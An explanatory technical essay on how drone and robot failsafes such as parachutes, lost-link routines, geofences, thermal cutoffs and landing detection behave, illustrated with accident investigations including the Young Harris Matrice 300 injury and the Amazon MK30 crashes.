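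The parachute would not have made the descent safe even if the line had held. The impact energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. The empty drone weighed 11.2 kg and would have come down under the parachute at about 4.6 m/s, which gives:

½ × 11.2 × 4.6² ≈ 118 joules

The STSB compares this with a traditional threshold of 80 joules for fatal injury. American rules from 2021 are much stricter, with limits of about 15 joules for unrestricted flight over people and 34 joules for restricted flight. Without a parachute, a 100 m fall gives the same drone up to 11,000 joules, minus losses to air resistance. A working parachute would therefore have removed about 99% of the energy, but the remainder would still have been well above all three thresholds.

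A Matternet flight director was watching the drone remotely and could order it to hold, land or return. The vibration did not show up in the data he was monitoring, and he lost control as soon as the software ended the flight. The STSB recommended changing the conditions that trigger termination and bringing flights to a controlled end. It also pointed to newer ArduPilot software that can compare three estimates. With only two, the software can detect a disagreement but can't identify the wrong estimate. A third lets it isolate the faulty one and keep the drone flying, which gives the flight director more time.

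The drone was already swinging beyond its normal tilt limit, so carrying on was not safe either. A controlled landing might have failed, but the software did not attempt one. It triggered the most severe action with no information about who was below.

### When the drone loses its position

Another Matternet drone of the same type had ended its own flight in January 2019, within seconds of losing its GPS signal. PX4 tries milder actions before ending a flight. It treats the position estimate as invalid when no sensor has measured the drone's speed or horizontal position for a set time. On a hovering drone, it also treats the estimate as invalid when the estimated error grows too large.

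If a drone running PX4 loses its position estimate while a pilot is flying by hand in a mode that needs one, it switches to a mode that holds height but leaves the pilot to control sideways drift. If it has no height estimate either, it only keeps itself level. The pilot then has to react quickly, which is difficult in a confined space. In June 2024, a Mavic 3 Cine filming inside a building in Northumberland lost its GPS position and began to drift. It hit a wall and fell onto a film extra, according to the AAIB's list.

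If manual control is lost too, or the drone was already flying itself, PX4 works through three actions:

- Return, if it still has a valid global position and a home position.
- Land, if it has a local position estimate. This tells the drone how it is moving relative to a starting point, even if it doesn't know its coordinates. A downward-looking camera can help to provide it.
- Descend, if it has no position estimate at all. A multicopter then comes down without being able to correct for drift.

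A drone often cannot return after a GPS failure, so it may land or descend where it is instead. A plane in descend mode first circles at a fixed bank angle for a set time, in case it can determine its position again, and then descends.

PX4's version 2.0 lets owners replace the descent with flight termination, which is intended for unpiloted vehicles that carry a parachute. The replacement makes sense only if the owner has good reason to trust the parachute more than a powered descent. The accident in Zurich shows why the owner should test the parachute's attachment as well as its release.

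Even in a blind descent, the drone must be able to sense which way up it is. CHIRP (2022) also printed a report from the pilot of a home-built quadcopter whose vibration stopped it from tracking its attitude, meaning its tilt and direction. All of its failsafes depended on controlling attitude, so none could work, and it flew away and came down out of control. A parachute that works without the autopilot may be the only useful protection in such a case.

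### When nobody can be asked

When the link is lost, the operator can't stop the drone from doing something dangerous, so the settings the owner chose before the flight have to be good enough. The main ones are how long the drone should wait and what it should do next.

ArduPilot's software for planes responds to a lost signal in two stages. After a short timeout, the plane by default starts to circle, because turning may help its antenna pick up the signal again. If the signal is still missing after a longer timeout, the plane normally returns home. The owner can also set the plane to continue any automatic mission it is flying, which can be the safest choice if the route is clear and already ends in a landing.

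Who has control when the link comes back depends on how long it was gone. If it comes back during the first stage, the plane resumes its previous mode. If it comes back during the second, the plane stays in return mode unless the pilot moved the mode switch while the link was down, in which case the plane immediately enters the newly selected mode. A pilot who tries every switch position in a panic may therefore cancel the return accidentally.

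PX4 has separate timeouts and actions for losing manual control and losing the ground station, and owners can disable either response in particular modes. For people who fly several drones from one ground station, PX4 can also switch to an ordinary hold when manual control is lost, without raising a failsafe alarm. This is convenient if the operator expects the loss, but an unexpected loss will then look like a normal hold.

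The drone also has to detect that it has lost the radio link. Some receivers can send preset stick and switch positions when they lose the signal, and with one ArduPilot setting the autopilot treats these as real commands. ArduPilot warns that this can be dangerous for a quadplane, which is a plane with extra rotors for vertical landing. For example, a low battery might make the quadplane begin an emergency landing far from home. If it drops out of radio range as it descends, the receiver sends its preset command to return, even though the operator never gave it. The autopilot then abandons the landing and flies on until the battery runs out. ArduPilot recommends a receiver that sends nothing when the signal is lost.

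A lost-link routine may also fail to run as written. On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout about 75 minutes into a test flight. This Northrop Grumman helicopter drone weighs 3,150 pounds, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The drone should have returned to base, but it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station.

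The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) quotes Navy captain Tim Dunigan as saying the drone had travelled 23 miles. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it was still about 40 miles from Washington. The Navy's official statement, printed by FlightGlobal (2010), attributed the incident to a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its preprogrammed procedures. The Navy restricted the drones' operations and developed a software fix. The Register also mentions an "unfortunate user action", which is not in the statement FlightGlobal printed.

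The Navy did not explain the anomaly in its statement. A second ground station could reach the drone, so the drone's own radio was evidently working by then. An independent way of contacting the drone was more useful that day than the automatic return. Lost-link software is also unusually hard to trust, because it rarely runs in normal use and the operator cannot correct it when it does.

A US Air Force RQ-4B Global Hawk crashed on 6 August 2021 after a pilot's workstation locked up during a flight near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, according to the Air Force's accident board, whose account CHIRP (2022) reprints. The pilot could no longer control the aircraft, and it headed back to base on a preset route. But the radio link from that control station was still active. The pilot should have cut it but did not, so the aircraft failed to descend as the route required. It arrived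 too high to land and went around for another attempt.

After the pilot finally cut the link, a second crew took control from the station that handles takeoffs and landings. The second crew could have sent the aircraft a new route, but their pilot overrode its altitude instead, and it continued along the preset route at the wrong height. Neither that pilot nor the instructor noticed that the aircraft was about 4,000 feet too high when it reached the start of its final approach. It tried to land anyway, overshot and crashed in a field 6.8 miles north of the runway. The crash destroyed the $64 million aircraft but hurt nobody.

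The board blamed the second pilot's choice of command and the instructor's failure to step in. It listed the first pilot's delay in cutting the link and the workstation lockup as significant contributing factors. CHIRP emphasizes the crews' poor understanding of what the aircraft would do next. That seems the more useful lesson for a designer, because the crew had changed one part of an automatic plan and left the rest running. After such a change, the autopilot should check that the new height still allows a landing and, if it doesn't, go around again. The lockup also shows that a radio signal is a poor test of whether anybody is in control, because the Global Hawk still had a link to its first station when the pilot there could no longer fly it.

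## Obstacle avoidance and geofences that refuse a command

The failsafes described so far take over the whole flight. Obstacle avoidance and geofences usually leave the pilot flying and block only movements that would bring the drone too close to a wall or take it across a boundary. A geofence is a boundary stored in software that either stops the drone or triggers an action when the drone crosses it. The battery and radio link may both be fine when a movement is blocked, so a pilot who can't see the reason may well assume that the drone is broken.

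### Seeing an obstacle in time to stop

Obstacle avoidance starts with a measurement of distance, usually from pairs of cameras, lasers, radar or ultrasound. The software compares the distance to the nearest object ahead with the distance the machine needs to stop, and slows the machine if the margin is too small. The distance it needs is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + the gap to leave

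Suppose a drone's sensors can detect obstacles up to 20 m away, its software takes half a second to react, it brakes at 3 m/s², and it must stop 2 m short of any obstacle. Its top safe speed is then 9 m/s, because it travels 4.5 m while reacting and 13.5 m while braking, which leaves the 2 m gap. At 18 m/s it would need 65 m, more than three times the sensors' range.

This is one reason why many camera drones switch obstacle avoidance off in sport mode, their fastest mode. Keeping it on would mean limiting the speed, which would defeat the purpose of the mode. But a pilot who selects sport mode to make headway against the wind, as the police pilot at Poole did, may not be thinking about obstacles. Because one setting controls both, pilots can easily turn off the protection by accident, so the controller should at least show clearly that it is off.

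Pilots also have good reasons to turn avoidance off. An inspector can't take a photograph from 1 m away with a drone that stops at 2 m, and the same drone won't fly through most doorways. Low sun, dust or rain can make the sensors report obstacles in clear air. Missing a real obstacle is more dangerous, and cameras can miss glass, bare branches, power lines like the one in Sutton, and anything in poor light.

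When the sensors detect an obstacle, the software can stop the drone or steer around it. Stopping is easier to understand, because the pilot sees the drone halt and can decide what to do next. Steering keeps the flight going but moves the drone in a direction nobody commanded, possibly towards a side with less sensor coverage. Stopping is probably the better default when a pilot is at the controls. Steering is more useful during a return with no radio link, because a drone that stops in front of a tree will hover there until its battery runs low.

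### Robots stuck in a crowd

A robot on wheels can usually stop without using much energy or falling over, so its designers can make it cautious. In a crowd, however, a cautious robot may never find a path it classifies as safe. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

Predicting where people will go can make a robot stop unnecessarily. For example, a robot 0.6 m wide that keeps 0.5 m clear on each side needs a gap of 1.6 m. In a corridor 3 m wide, someone walking along one wall takes up 0.5 m and leaves 2.5 m free, which is more than enough. But if the software allows for the person drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s, then two seconds ahead that person could be anywhere in a strip 1.5 m wide. The remaining 1.5 m is too narrow, so the robot stops. With several people in the corridor, their possible positions soon cover all of it.

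People get through crowds because they expect others to make a little room. A robot can do something similar if its software predicts how people will respond to it, rather than treating them as randomly moving obstacles. It can also move forward slowly enough for people to step aside. Both methods depend on people cooperating, and a child or somebody looking at a phone may not. Letting the robot pass closer to people also gets it moving, but reduces the margin that protects them if a prediction is wrong.

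A stopped robot can itself be a hazard. On a narrow pavement it may force a wheelchair user into the road, even though its software records the stop as a success. Designers should therefore limit how long the robot can stand still before it backs out of the way or calls a remote operator. The operator needs a way to move it past whatever stopped it, ideally no faster than walking pace.

### Checking the ground before landing

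Many drones run one more obstacle check just before they land, using downward-facing sensors to detect whether the surface below is reasonably flat and clear. If the check fails, the drone stops its descent and hovers until the pilot moves it or confirms the landing.

The landing check protects whatever is below the drone, such as a parked car, but it can also block a landing the pilot wants to make, for example in long grass. A pilot who can see the spot should be able to confirm the landing. If nobody responds and the drone keeps hovering, its battery will eventually run out and it will fall onto whatever it was avoiding. A slow touchdown on a car roof is better than that, so a critically low battery should override the check.

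### A geofence with room to stop

A geofence needs no obstacle sensors, since the boundary is only a set of coordinates, but the drone still needs room to brake. PX4's ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it, which is too late if there is a busy road on the other side.

Version 2.0 of PX4 therefore adds a second boundary, the contingency geofence, inside the first, the emergency geofence. The names come from SORA, a framework that many countries use to approve complex drone operations. At the inner boundary, the drone holds its position by default, but the owner can choose a warning, a return or a landing instead. At the outer boundary, the owner can choose a more severe response, including flight termination. PX4 keeps termination disabled until the owner also changes a separate safety setting.

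The distance between the two boundaries has to be long enough for the drone to stop. For a multicopter, PX4 gives the minimum as

v² ÷ 2a

where v is the drone's maximum horizontal speed and a is its horizontal acceleration limit. For a drone that flies at up to 12 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s²:

12² ÷ (2 × 3) = 144 ÷ 6 = 24 m

Halving the speed to 6 m/s would reduce this to 6 m.

The 24 m figure holds only if the drone brakes at full strength from the first instant, but a multicopter has to tilt back before it can slow down. If its braking builds up steadily over one second, the drone covers 11.5 m in that second and is still moving at 10.5 m/s. It then needs another 18.4 m to stop, for a total of about 30 m. PX4 recommends adding more for a tailwind, position errors and slow control of the drone's tilt. An owner of this drone might reasonably choose 40 m. A fixed-wing plane can't stop in the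 air, so its margin should be at least the radius of the circle it flies while holding.

With two boundaries, the owner can also let the pilot override the inner one but not the outer one. After the drone stops at the inner boundary, the pilot can switch modes, take over and continue outwards. The outer boundary remains active, and if the owner has set it to terminate the flight, the pilot can't take over again after crossing it. This arrangement is sensible because the inner stop catches mistakes while leaving the pilot free to deal with situations the owner didn't foresee, and the outer action protects bystanders.

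PX4 also blocks some commands before the drone moves. It rejects a planned mission if any leg passes too close to the outer boundary, and it refuses to fly to a point beyond the inner one. For a single "go to" command, it checks only the destination, so the drone may set off and then stop at a boundary on the way. A drone that is already outside the inner boundary refuses commands to change altitude until the pilot brings it back inside, even if the pilot only wants it to climb over an obstacle.

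PX4 doesn't check that the margin is sensible, so the owner has to get the settings right. With a 24 m margin inside a fence with a 20 m radius, the drone would be in breach everywhere. The maximum altitude has no inner boundary, so the drone doesn't stop early as it climbs. All of this assumes that the fence code works, which has to be tested.

The most awkward gap is in how PX4 checks the places a drone returns to. It doesn't check rally points against the inner boundary, so a drone returning to a rally point inside the margin will trigger the fence on the way. It also accepts a fence plan that puts the home point inside the margin, though it won't let the motors start there unless the owner has set the inner boundary to do nothing. A similar check before takeoff could have prevented a serious injury in Georgia in 2021.

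### The Matrice 300 at Young Harris

On 6 May 2021, a pilot was demonstrating a DJI Matrice 300, a large quadcopter, to the local sheriff's office at Young Harris. He had flown the model for about 90 hours. The site was next to a prison, and DJI's software included a no-fly zone around the prison with a buffer about 66 feet (20 m) wide. The buffer allows for errors in the drone's position and control. A drone flying towards it slows down and stops at its outer edge. The pilot didn't know about the zone and set the home point inside the buffer before taking off.

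The operator flew the drone, which carried a camera and a spotlight, west over some woods at 393 feet. According to the 2022 *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), he said the drone stopped responding during the spotlight demonstration, so he started a return to home. The NTSB does not explain this first loss of response. The flight logs show that the drone flew back until it was 56 feet from the home point, where it reached the edge of the buffer and stopped. It was about 7 feet above the ground, over a vehicle in the parking lot.

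Three protections, each working correctly, now held the drone in place. The geofence kept it from reaching the home point, and the landing check kept it from landing on the vehicle. The pilot couldn't move it to a clear spot because return mode ignored his stick inputs.

The pilot could have solved the problem by leaving return mode and landing by hand. He left it four times, but each time he switched it back on within a few seconds, and the drone stopped responding to the sticks again. The NTSB doesn't say why. He may have thought the return button would make the drone land, or he may have tried the sticks at the wrong moments and concluded that they never worked. Either would be mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the machine is in.

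The pilot then took hold of the landing gear and tried to pull the drone away from the vehicles. The drone treated the pull as a disturbance and increased its thrust to stay where it was. He handed the controller to someone at the demonstration, who tried several times to shut down the motors on his instructions while he held on with both hands. Finally he tried to remove the batteries, and a propeller blade struck his right hand several times, damaging tendons and nerves. He held the drone for several more minutes until the batteries ran out.

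The logs record a battery installation error at 9% charge, which fits an attempt to pull a battery out. At 7%, the drone automatically began to land because its battery was critically low. By then the pilot also wanted it on the ground, but he was still holding it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the pilot's "decision to physically hold onto the drone's landing gear in flight". It listed his inadequate preflight planning and lack of airspace awareness as contributing factors. All of its findings concern the pilot or his knowledge of the area, not the drone's design.

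The pilot should not have grabbed the drone with its propellers turning, and checking the map beforehand would have shown him the restricted zone. But the design put him in that situation. The software accepted a home point that it would later refuse to fly to, then kept the drone in return mode, with the sticks disabled, when the return could no longer succeed. DJI's app displayed a restricted-zone warning when the drone stopped, but the pilot said he never saw a notification. Even if he had read it, he would still have needed to know to exit return mode.

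Either of two changes would probably have been enough. The app could have rejected the home point before takeoff, when the pilot could have fixed it by walking a short distance. Or the drone could have detected that it had stopped short of home and couldn't land, then handed control back to the pilot with a clear message to land it manually. The second change would also help with blocked returns that nobody could have predicted before the flight. Handing back control then carries little risk, because the drone is already hovering and will keep hovering if the pilot does nothing.

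### DJI replaces its no-fly zones with warnings

DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for small drones. According to Hunterbrook's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS*, a drone couldn't take off inside a zone and would slow down and hover at its border. If it got inside anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could only steer it sideways, as in the Dutch police drone's forced landing.

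DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes a no-fly rectangle 1.2 km wide that extends 3 km beyond each end of the runway. For a 3 km runway, the rectangle covered almost 11 square kilometres. Zones with height limits extended further out from the rectangle's corners.

Some people had good reasons to fly in these places, such as an airline inspecting its own aircraft. In November 2015, DJI announced a system that let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*, reported that users could register with a phone number and a credit card. For the strictest zones, they still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request. The same update added temporary restrictions, such as those around forest fires.

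DJI began replacing the hard limits with warnings in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024. The change reached the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) announced that former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on data from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The app alerts the pilot, who can still fly on. On 17 November 2025, DJI began extending the change to "all remaining international markets", and it planned to close its unlocking service in early 2026.

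DJI's main argument is that the operator is responsible for a flight. In a post defending the American change, the company pointed out that regulators had more than ten years to make geofencing compulsory and chose other measures, such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity. DJI also gave practical reasons. Pilots could get instant approval from the FAA's automated system to fly near an airport but then have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone, which was a serious problem for emergency services. And DJI based its airport zones on an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's map.

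These are strong reasons to fix the map and the unlocking process, but weaker reasons to remove the block. DJI could, in principle, have linked its unlocking process to the FAA's approvals, so that an FAA approval also unlocked the drone. Its claim that the system was always meant to educate rather than enforce is also hard to accept, because the system prevented drones from taking off.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change in posts quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas*. He wrote that there was substantial evidence over the years that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. The pilot at Young Harris was one of them, despite 1,500 hours of flying all types of aircraft. DroneXL's *DJI Gives Pilots Full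 Airspace Control. The World Holds Its Breath* (2025) adds that people can dismiss a warning as quickly as a cookie notice, and that Remote ID doesn't cover every drone. According to Engadget, the old fences did cover drones under 250 g, so the change removes a safeguard on some of the drones that are hardest to trace.

Other critics suspected retaliation, because the announcement came ten days after the US Department of Commerce took a step towards banning DJI's drones. DJI denied this, and the European change a year earlier supports the denial. DJI also said there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, but neither its post nor Schulman's posts, as Engadget quotes them, gave any figures. The dispute depends on how many accidental incursions the hard limits used to prevent, which neither side has estimated.

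An accident often cited in this argument occurred on 8 January 2025, when a DJI drone collided with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, damaging it and temporarily putting it out of service. DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) reports that the drone's pilot received 14 days in federal prison, 30 days of home detention and a $156,000 fine.

The collision is weak evidence for either side. It happened five days before the American change, so the switch to warnings can't have caused it. But it doesn't show that hard fences were useless either, because the aircraft's path that day appears to have stayed outside the temporary flight restrictions around the fires, as Moore points out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. If so, even a perfect geofence would have had no boundary to enforce at the collision site.

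DJI announced the change for international markets, and hard limits seem to remain in mainland China. Xinhua's *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手* (2026) reports that a court in Shenzhen sentenced a man to eight months in prison in June 2026 for removing no-fly and height limits from drones and selling them. Xinhua doesn't name the manufacturer, but Yu's *无人机闯入浦东机场管制空域，“黑飞”背后衍生黑灰产业链* (2026) describes police cases in Shanghai that involved software for removing the limits from DJI drones. Hard limits are evidently better at preventing mistakes than at stopping people who are willing to pay to get round them.

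In an action plan published in February 2026, the European Commission said it intended to propose new drone rules by the third quarter of the year. According to Unmanned Airspace's *European Commission proposes radical overhaul of the European Union's C-UAS capabilities*, these would prevent a drone from taking off until somebody had entered an operator identification number. They would also extend registration and remote identification to drones above 100 g. Unlike a geofence, the takeoff block would not keep a drone away from an airport once a number had been entered.

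## Protections that cut power: heat, current and false landings

Some protections cut power to one motor or to the whole machine. They exist mainly to protect a component from heat or a damaging current, or to stop the propellers once a drone has landed. Any of them can bring a drone down if it triggers in the air, whereas a drone that stops at a geofence still has power, so the pilot can fly it somewhere else.

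### How a thermal shutoff works

The heat produced in a motor's windings is proportional to the square of the current, so a robot arm that draws twice the current to hold a heavier load produces four times the heat. If the windings get too hot, their insulation breaks down and the motor fails.

A thermal shutoff starts with an estimate of the winding temperature. A sensor inside the windings gives the best reading, but a sensor on the motor's casing lags behind them. Many motor controllers therefore calculate the temperature from the current. If the current stays constant, the windings eventually settle at

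air temperature + current² × electrical resistance × thermal resistance

where thermal resistance is the rise in temperature for each watt of heat. Take a joint motor with an electrical resistance of 0.5 ohms and a thermal resistance of 2°C per watt, drawing 10 amps in a room at 25°C. It would settle at 25 + 10² × 0.5 × 2 = 125°C. It gets there gradually, covering about 63% of the remaining gap every five minutes.

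Suppose the designer has set this motor to reduce power at 80°C, cut it off at 100°C and allow a restart once it cools to 70°C.

- After four minutes at 10 amps, the motor reaches 80°C and the controller limits the current to 7 amps. This halves the heat, and the motor settles at 74°C.
- If the controller doesn't reduce the current, the motor reaches 100°C after about seven minutes and the controller cuts the power.
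- The motor then needs about two and a half minutes to cool to 70°C, when the controller allows it to run again.

The restart temperature has to be well below the cutoff. If the motor could restart at 99°C, it would repeatedly cool for four seconds, run for twelve and cut out. Once the motor has cooled, the controller should still wait for a command before moving the arm, because somebody may have reached in to find out why it stopped.

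Cutting the current to an arm's motor from 10 amps to 7 reduces its turning force by about 30%, because the force is roughly proportional to the current. If the arm needs all 10 amps to hold its load, the load will start to sink. Many industrial arms have brakes that engage when the power goes off, and for these, shutting off the power completely may be safer than reducing it.

Restarting the controller to clear the fault can also erase the calculated temperature. If the software resets its estimate to 25°C when the motor is at 100°C, it will allow another seven minutes at 10 amps, and the windings will reach about 119°C. The controller should store the last estimate and the time, or treat the motor as hot until a sensor shows otherwise.

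### Batteries that disconnect themselves

Many lithium batteries contain a small circuit that measures each cell's voltage, the current and the temperature. If any of these measurements stays outside its limits for longer than a set delay, the circuit opens an electronic switch to disconnect the battery. The delay may be several seconds for a low voltage but has to be a tiny fraction of a second for a short circuit, which can start a fire.

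A low-voltage cutoff can act while the battery still has usable charge. For example, a cell that measures 3.3 volts at rest and has an internal resistance of 0.01 ohms drops by 0.4 volts, to 2.9, at 40 amps. If the battery disconnects at 3.0 volts, a long climb at full throttle could trigger the cutoff. The current then stops and the cell returns to 3.3 volts. A circuit that reconnected at 3.1 volts would switch on again immediately, then off again under the same load. Battery designers can prevent this by requiring someone to remove the load or connect a charger before the battery reconnects.

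Cutting power to protect the hardware works well in a power tool but is dangerous in a flying drone. A thermal shutoff may stop only one motor, but disconnecting the battery also switches off the autopilot and radio, unless they have a separate supply. Without them, the drone can't land itself or send a warning, and a parachute will open only if it has its own power and trigger. This is why DJI keeps the Matrice 4's over-discharge protection off during flight.

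### Saving the part or the machine

An overheating drone motor needs a different response in flight than on a workbench. The autopilot should first warn the pilot and limit fast climbs and high speeds, then land while it still has enough thrust. Any limit on motor thrust must leave enough to hover. If a drone's motors can lift twice its weight, reducing their maximum thrust to 70% still leaves 1.4 times its weight. Reducing it to 45% leaves only 0.9 times its weight, so the drone will sink whatever the pilot does with the throttle. With a heavy payload, a smaller reduction is enough to make it sink.

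Cutting power to one motor is sometimes defensible on a drone with six or eight, particularly if the motor has jammed and is about to catch fire, because the drone may be able to keep flying without it. A quadcopter usually can't fly on three motors, so its software should keep an overheating motor running until the drone lands, even if that ruins the motor. Software should treat the battery in much the same way during flight, although a short circuit may leave no good option.

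Underwater vehicles show how much the right response depends on where the machine is. Many owners use a program called QGroundControl to configure vehicles that run ArduSub, the version of ArduPilot for submersibles. Its guide, *Safety Setup (ArduPilot)*, lists only two options for high internal temperature or pressure, "Disabled" and "Warn only". For a leak, the owner can also choose to make the vehicle surface.

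The guide doesn't explain the difference, but it makes sense because water inside the hull can quickly destroy the electronics and sink the vehicle, while heat usually builds up slowly enough for the pilot to finish a manoeuvre or reduce the load. A warning is of little use if nobody is watching, but ArduSub has separate failsafes for losing the pilot's input or the ground station. The owner can set the vehicle to surface when it loses contact with the ground station.

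Stopping the motors has much milder effects on some machines than on others. In QGroundControl, the owner of a wheeled rover can set it to hold and switch off its motors after a crash, which is sensible because the wheels could otherwise keep pushing against whatever it hit. A submersible that floats when its thrusters stop will drift up, while a legged robot may fall over.

The designer has to allow for the fall even when a motor cut protects people rather than a component. The AAIB (2025) describes a Uvify IFO, a small light-show drone, that left its formation and climbed to 196 m. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted its position and altitude estimates. The software calculated that the drone was descending, so it added thrust. When the drone climbed out of its geofence, the motors cut automatically, and the drone landed in a hedge 50 m beyond the area kept clear of people.

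The motor cut stopped a runaway climb, and letting the climb continue could have been worse. But a fall from 196 m takes at least 6.3 seconds, long enough for a drone moving sideways at 8 m/s to travel 50 m. An area large enough for the planned show may therefore be too small to contain a drone that falls after a motor cut.

### When the software decides that the drone has landed

A drone has to stop its propellers after landing because otherwise it may tip over or injure someone who walks up to it. The software therefore has to detect when the drone has landed, and a false detection in flight has the same effect as a motor failure.

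On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone dropped a package at a dummy house on the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and flew back to its landing pad. At 217 feet (66 m) above the ground, it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg article based partly on NTSB documents, reports that faulty readings from lidar sensors, which measure height with laser pulses, caused the software to register that the drones had landed. A software update had made the sensors more prone to such errors.

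In one of the crashes, the software stopped the motors after a new update caused a false altitude reading. The NTSB's finding, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, describes this as "a loss of engine power", which could easily suggest that the motors failed.

Sources disagree about the role of rain. Claims Journal reports that the drones were flying through light rain and that the NTSB said the update had made the sensors more vulnerable to it. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's copy of the report lists conditions suitable for visual flight, which doesn't rule out light rain. Rain may explain the false readings, but the more serious design fault was that a false height reading could stop the motors so far above the ground.

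Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar sensor and two squat switches, which were metal prongs that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Claims Journal's unnamed sources said the software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. If so, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors, because both switches would still have indicated that the drone was flying.

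Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. Its reasons are unclear, but one source suggested that the switches mattered less because the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet instead of landing in customers' gardens. An Amazon spokesperson called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She also said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Amazon later changed the drone to use several sensor inputs, so that an errant lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The older arrangement had provided the same protection, although switches can stick or break.

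Switches alone are not enough. On 4 June 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing an uncrewed prototype of a passenger aircraft with eight lift motors at Manassas, Virginia. The test team noticed data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds, and the pilot on the ground ordered an automatic landing. The aircraft descended slightly before its motors went to idle, and it fell onto the runway, breaking its tail booms.

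This aircraft had squat switches, but according to the NTSB, its software entered ground mode if either the switches closed or the aircraft recorded a sudden change in acceleration. Vibration through the airframe exceeded the threshold for such a change, so the software entered ground mode even though the switches had not closed. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which could have shown that it was still in the air, but the landing software wasn't using it in this test.

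The way the software combines the sensors' readings matters as much as the number of sensors. Suppose each sensor falsely detects a landing on one flight in 1,000, misses a real landing equally often, and fails independently of the others.

| Rule for stopping the motors | False landing | Missed landing |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
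| Both of two sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Any two of three sensors | about 1 in 333,000 | about 1 in 333,000 |

Aurora's software used the second rule, which is good at detecting real landings but poor at rejecting false ones. For an aircraft, rejecting false landings matters more. After a missed landing, the propellers keep turning on the ground until somebody switches them off, but a false landing at 66 m cuts the power and the aircraft hits the ground in less than four seconds, too soon for anyone to do much about it.

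Real sensors don't fail independently. Mud can jam both squat switches, and the two MK30s crashed within minutes of each other after the same update. Amazon also found that dust could interfere with altitude readings at its Arizona site, and it paused flights in January 2025. The FAA approved changes to the altitude sensing in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

The software could also test whether the drone has landed before stopping the motors. If it reduces thrust by 20% for half a second, a drone on the ground stays where it is, while a hovering drone sinks about 25 cm and reaches a downward speed of about 1 m/s. The drone's motion sensors should detect this movement, and the software can then restore the thrust. Strong vibration might spoil this test too, so it should not be the only check.

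The MK30 has a failsafe for serious trouble in flight. FLYING describes a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone switches to vertical flight and scans for a clear place to land. An MK30 made one after hitting an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025. At Pendleton, the software had already treated the flight as finished, so presumably nothing triggered this routine.

### Surgical robots that stop during an operation

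A surgical robot may have instruments inside a patient when it detects a fault. Continuing to move with a faulty sensor could injure the patient, but if the robot stops, the team has to restart it, finish the operation another way or postpone the rest.

Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013. They used software to extract details from the written descriptions and then checked the results by hand. In 536 reports, or 5%, the robot had a system error, meaning that it showed an error code or entered a fault state, which the team could not always clear. The teams responded as follows:

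- They restarted the system in 231 cases.
- They converted 330 operations to a method without the robot.
- They rescheduled 133 operations.

These figures add up to more than 536 because a team might try a restart and then convert the operation anyway. System errors made up 5% of the reports but accounted for about 42% of all conversions and half of all reschedulings. Across all problem types, 1,104 reports described an interrupted procedure.

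The system-error reports include 23 injuries and one death, but the counts don't show whether the stop, the original fault or something else caused the harm. They also don't separate necessary stops from false alarms. There is good reason for such stops, because another 1,078 reports involved instruments operating unintentionally, such as by moving without control, and these included 52 injuries and two deaths.

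The database can't provide a reliable failure rate. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because many events go unreported. About 98% of the reports came from manufacturers and distributors. The researchers also found 160 reports that mentioned an injury but that the sender had mislabelled as a malfunction or "other".

Changes in reporting also make trends hard to interpret. Adverse events averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007. Robots may have malfunctioned more often without hurting people more often, or manufacturers may have reported more minor faults.

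A stop probably matters more in some types of surgery than in others. From 2007 to 2013, teams switched to surgery without the robot in about 90 of every 100,000 heart, chest, head and neck operations, compared with 29 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. These figures include switches made for any reason, and the first group includes more complex operations. Still, a hospital that uses a robot for those operations should have the staff and instruments ready to continue without it.

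### Battle short

Military equipment sometimes has a switch that bypasses its protective shutoffs, because a shutdown in combat could be worse than damage to the equipment. The US Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007) defines a battleshort as "a switch used to bypass normal interlocks in mission critical equipment" during battle conditions. Mission-critical equipment here means equipment whose shutdown would make the mission fail.

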